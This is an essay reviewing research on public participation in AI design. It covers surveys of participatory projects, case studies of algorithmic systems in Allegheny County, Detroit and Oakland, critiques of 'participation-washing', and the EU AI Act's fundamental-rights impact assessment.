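A single ladder also hides the fact that people can have a lot of power over one question and none over another. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* deals with this by asking four questions about each project: why it needs participation, what is on the table, who takes part and in what form. Each answer gets one of the four modes that Suresh and colleagues used to rate public input to language models:

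- consult: people express preferences, and others decide;
- include: people discuss options that the designers have already set;
- collaborate: people help to create the designs from which someone will choose;
- own: people decide both how the process works and what comes out of it.

A tenants' committee might own the choice of minimum scores for the repair tool, while the association only consults it about who should build the tool and never asks it whether to have one. The framework doesn't treat ownership as the right goal for every project, which seems sensible, since few tenants want to spend their free time choosing a software supplier.

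### What participants could change

Only 8 of the 80 projects in the paper's 2023 survey let participants influence the model, its objective or its decision threshold, and none let them rule out AI. Yet 52 of the projects aimed to align the system with stakeholders' preferences and values, so at least 44 had that aim but gave participants no say in any of these choices.

All 80 projects involved people in decisions about the user interface, such as how the system explained its output. A clear explanation might help a tenant challenge her place in the queue, but it doesn't change how the tool ranks everyone else.

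Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the projects, and only 18 projects met the same people more than once. Someone who attends a single workshop can't check whether the developers did what she asked, or object if they didn't. Just three projects involved community members from start to finish.

Twelve people who had worked on some of these projects explained in interviews why participation stayed so limited. Those in industry had to fit participation to performance targets set by senior management, and one described having to "fight more with management" on behalf of stakeholders. Academics had to publish quickly and find money for students, and some projects lasted only a semester. One interviewee had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would ever change their plans because of what participants wanted.

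Sometimes another body had already made the main decision. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work that covered 56 papers, reports that several public-sector interviewees worked under legislation that required an AI risk assessment tool. Stakeholders could discuss how to use the tool but not whether to use it. An evaluator in that position can't reopen the question, and should tell participants so before asking for their time. Objections to the tool itself are better directed to legislators.

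Some teams used stand-ins instead of asking the people affected, with teachers playing children and actors playing patients. A teacher who imagines being a child can spot a confusing screen, but the child still has no say. One interviewee regretted starting with the people who were easiest to contact, because this left out the people the project was meant to benefit. The interviews have a similar gap, since the researchers spoke to people who ran projects but not to people who took part in them.

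### The 2026 atlas

The newer *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a different impression. It presents a public atlas of 131 participatory AI projects and records the stages at which people took part. Many projects involved people at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
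| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Mushkani also classified 39 of the projects as community-led and only 6 as public consultation, whereas consultation dominated in the 2023 survey. The difference between the two samples is not enough to establish rapid progress.

The atlas and the survey differ mainly in what they include. The atlas takes only projects with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions, and it excludes user testing that lacks such influence. The survey included papers that reported participatory methods, even if those methods gave participants little influence. Many of the projects that made the survey's results look poor might not have qualified for the atlas.

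The two studies also used different sources. The survey drew on computing and AI conferences, while the atlas combines an existing collection of 95 projects with further cases from research and practice, including city registers of algorithms and community-run language projects. The atlas's projects began between 2006 and 2026, so many are no newer than those in the survey. They also count different things. A project can enter the atlas's "problem formulation" row because residents helped define the problem, while the survey covered what participants could influence in a system that somebody had already decided to build.

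Mushkani warns that the figures describe the collection and don't estimate how common each kind of participation is. The searches relied mainly on English and German sources, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe. He marks 70 records as core cases and the other 61 as cases to treat cautiously or review.

The 57 projects in which people took part in evaluation are the most interesting to an evaluator, but the count doesn't show how often a bad result led anyone to change the system or switch it off.

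### Three public systems in the United States

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) tried to trace what happens to objections through 22 documents about three American cases: eight on a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven on facial recognition in Detroit, and seven on surveillance technology in Oakland, California. The documents include contracts, evaluations, policies, ordinances, minutes and a news report of public testimony. For each one, they noted whether it quotes members of the public, what words it uses for their contribution and for the decision, where their views appear, and which known objections are missing.

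They argue that public agencies fall into a "legibility trap". An agency can account only for participation it has recorded, so it sets categories in advance, such as the number of meetings or types of feedback. Suppose 40 tenants tell the housing association they don't want a computer ranking their requests. If the feedback form has boxes only for accuracy, speed and ease of use, staff may file all 40 objections under "accuracy". The association could then improve the tool's accuracy and report that it had responded to every comment.

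In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a tool that assigns a family a risk score when someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child maltreatment. The county commissioned an ethical review and later evaluations, and its FAQ mentions six project meetings for community input. The stakeholders named in one evaluation were the child welfare agency's staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that recorded affected families as participants.

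In separate research, families objected to treating poverty as a sign that a child is at risk. The official documents don't mention this objection as input that the county considered or rejected. The ethical reviewers wrote that they could hardly conceive of an argument against using the most accurate instrument available. This assumes that the county should be predicting risk to children from such data.

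The call screeners may have had more influence than anyone who attended a meeting, because they could depart from the score. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 study in which the algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of reports sent for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. They could do this because of their jobs, not because of the consultation.

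In 2017 the Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition software without public input or the city council's approval. They linked the software to a network of cameras called Project Green Light. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing the technology at council hearings. At one hearing, the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the technology was racially biased, and that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit used it on Black residents. The council voted to extend the contract. One member, James Tate, explained that victims of crime wanted every possible tool.

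A defender of the council could reply that elected representatives heard an objection and outvoted it, as happens in any democracy. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one more preference about public safety, but that is a matter of interpretation. The timing seems a stronger ground for complaint, since the police had been using the software for about three years before this vote.

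In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. It has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and Petty objected that the police would decide what those were. Pandey and Saxena describe Detroit as a case of "absorption without consequence". That is too strong if, as they also write, the ordinance was a direct response to years of organising. But the ordinance came too late to prevent the purchase people had been protesting.

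In Oakland, the objectors gained a legal role before the later purchases came up. After residents organised against a planned surveillance centre, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. Under a later ordinance, the council may approve a surveillance technology only after it considers the commission's recommendation and determines that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

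Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's better result to four conditions. The requirement for approval was law before each consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify each technology, and it had to report every year. They compare this to UTOPIA, where the workers' influence rested on unions that the employer didn't control.

The commission's power is limited. The council has to consider its recommendation but doesn't have to follow it. A lawsuit in 2021 accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents that the commission had requested, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue those requests. Pandey and Saxena show that the commission gained a guaranteed place in the decision, but they don't give an example of a technology that Oakland turned down because of it.

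### What the documents cannot prove

Official documents are good evidence of what an agency put on record, but much weaker evidence of what its officials heard or why they acted. The objection about poverty is missing from Allegheny County's record, but that doesn't show that nobody involved knew of it. Someone could have raised it at a meeting whose minutes left it out. The developers may also have learned of it in other ways. Rhema Vaithianathan, first author of the county's report on developing the tool, also co-wrote the separate research with families, published in 2019.

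Pandey and Saxena write that they included one community-produced document for each case, but their list has none for Allegheny, so the comparison there depends on outside research. They settled coding disagreements by discussion and report no measure of how often they agreed. They also argue that repeatedly asking people to testify without answering them damages their sense of being able to act. This is plausible, and Petty said she was "beyond exhausted", but establishing it would take interviews with many more participants.

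Three cases are also too few to show which of Oakland's conditions made the difference. Besides its ordinance, the city had a galvanising controversy and an experienced local privacy group with legal expertise. People sometimes stop a system without an ordinance, as in St Paul, where the authorities dropped their plan to predict juvenile delinquency after residents protested. Those residents succeeded by opposing the plan in public rather than by taking part in a design process, which fits Pandey and Saxena's view that the force has to come from outside the agency's own consultation.

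### Whether empty participation is worse than none

Consulting people after an organisation has made up its mind can waste their time and make it look as if they agreed to the decision. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. In urban planning, for example, some cities require workshops before they will approve a project, but experts can hold these workshops without taking anyone's needs into account. Making participation compulsory doesn't solve the problem if the organisation only has to prove that a meeting took place.

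Participation tends to shrink as a product spreads. A company can afford workshops in one city while it develops the product, but it hopes to sell in a hundred cities without paying for workshops in each. People in the later cities then get a system that people in the first city helped shape.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the problem to the British Empire, which in the 1920s governed parts of Africa through local chiefs and so gave colonial rule an appearance of local participation. They conclude that activities organised by private companies can't replace democratic politics. Citizens have a right to hold a government to account, but an invitation to a company's workshop gives people no such right. Even an excellent workshop on facial recognition would not give a software vendor the authority to decide that the police may use the technology.

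Two cases from Birhane and colleagues show what can give participants more control. More than 400 people from over 20 countries worked together on machine translation for African languages and produced 46 benchmarks. They ran the project themselves, but Birhane and colleagues worry that companies could use the results to improve their products and give nothing back. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. They then refused to let companies have the data, and insisted that any technology developed from it be built by Māori and directly benefit them. They could enforce that refusal because they held the recordings.

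Practitioners can still make a reasonable case for limited participation. The interviewee who said two hours was better than nothing also called getting "80% closer to something" a win. If a tenant notices in two hours that the online form has no option for a gas leak, she may prevent an accident, regardless of how much power she had over the design.

That case doesn't cover the token participation that *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* warns about, which can also exploit the people who take part. The two-hour session is worth having as long as the association describes it as two hours spent on a form. It does harm if the association later tells its board that tenants "co-designed" the tool, and the board turns down a request for an independent review because tenants were already consulted.

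An evaluator can reduce this risk by finding out, before recruiting anyone, which decisions are still open and who will make them. Participants can then decide whether the exercise is worth their time. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish dissenting testimony, including demands not to deploy a system. An evaluator could do the same and print the organisation's answer beside each demand. By their own argument, though, better records alone would achieve little. They also want independent, publicly funded reviewers and a yearly review that a system must pass to stay in use.

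Counting how many decisions changed can also undervalue participation. Birhane and colleagues point out that many of its benefits, such as knowledge, contacts and confidence, build up slowly and are hard to measure. Detroit's campaigners lost the vote in 2020 but got an ordinance a year later, so an evaluator who stopped counting after the vote would have recorded a failure.

### The EU's impact assessment

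Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include certain systems for hiring, policing and deciding on welfare benefits. The housing association's repair tool may well not be on that list.

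The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups that the system is likely to affect in that setting and the specific harms they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how anyone can complain. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results.

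Listing the affected groups and the possible harms to each resembles the first steps of a VSD stakeholder analysis, and it includes people who never use the system. But Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to consult any of them. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties, suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. Article 27 also doesn't give affected people a veto or require the organisation to wait for the authority's approval.

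The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives new dates for high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, which are the ones Article 27 covers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. From December 2027, a European agency with a tool like Allegheny County's could have to name the families it affects, describe what a wrong score might do to them and set up a way to complain, but it could still complete the assessment without speaking to any parents.
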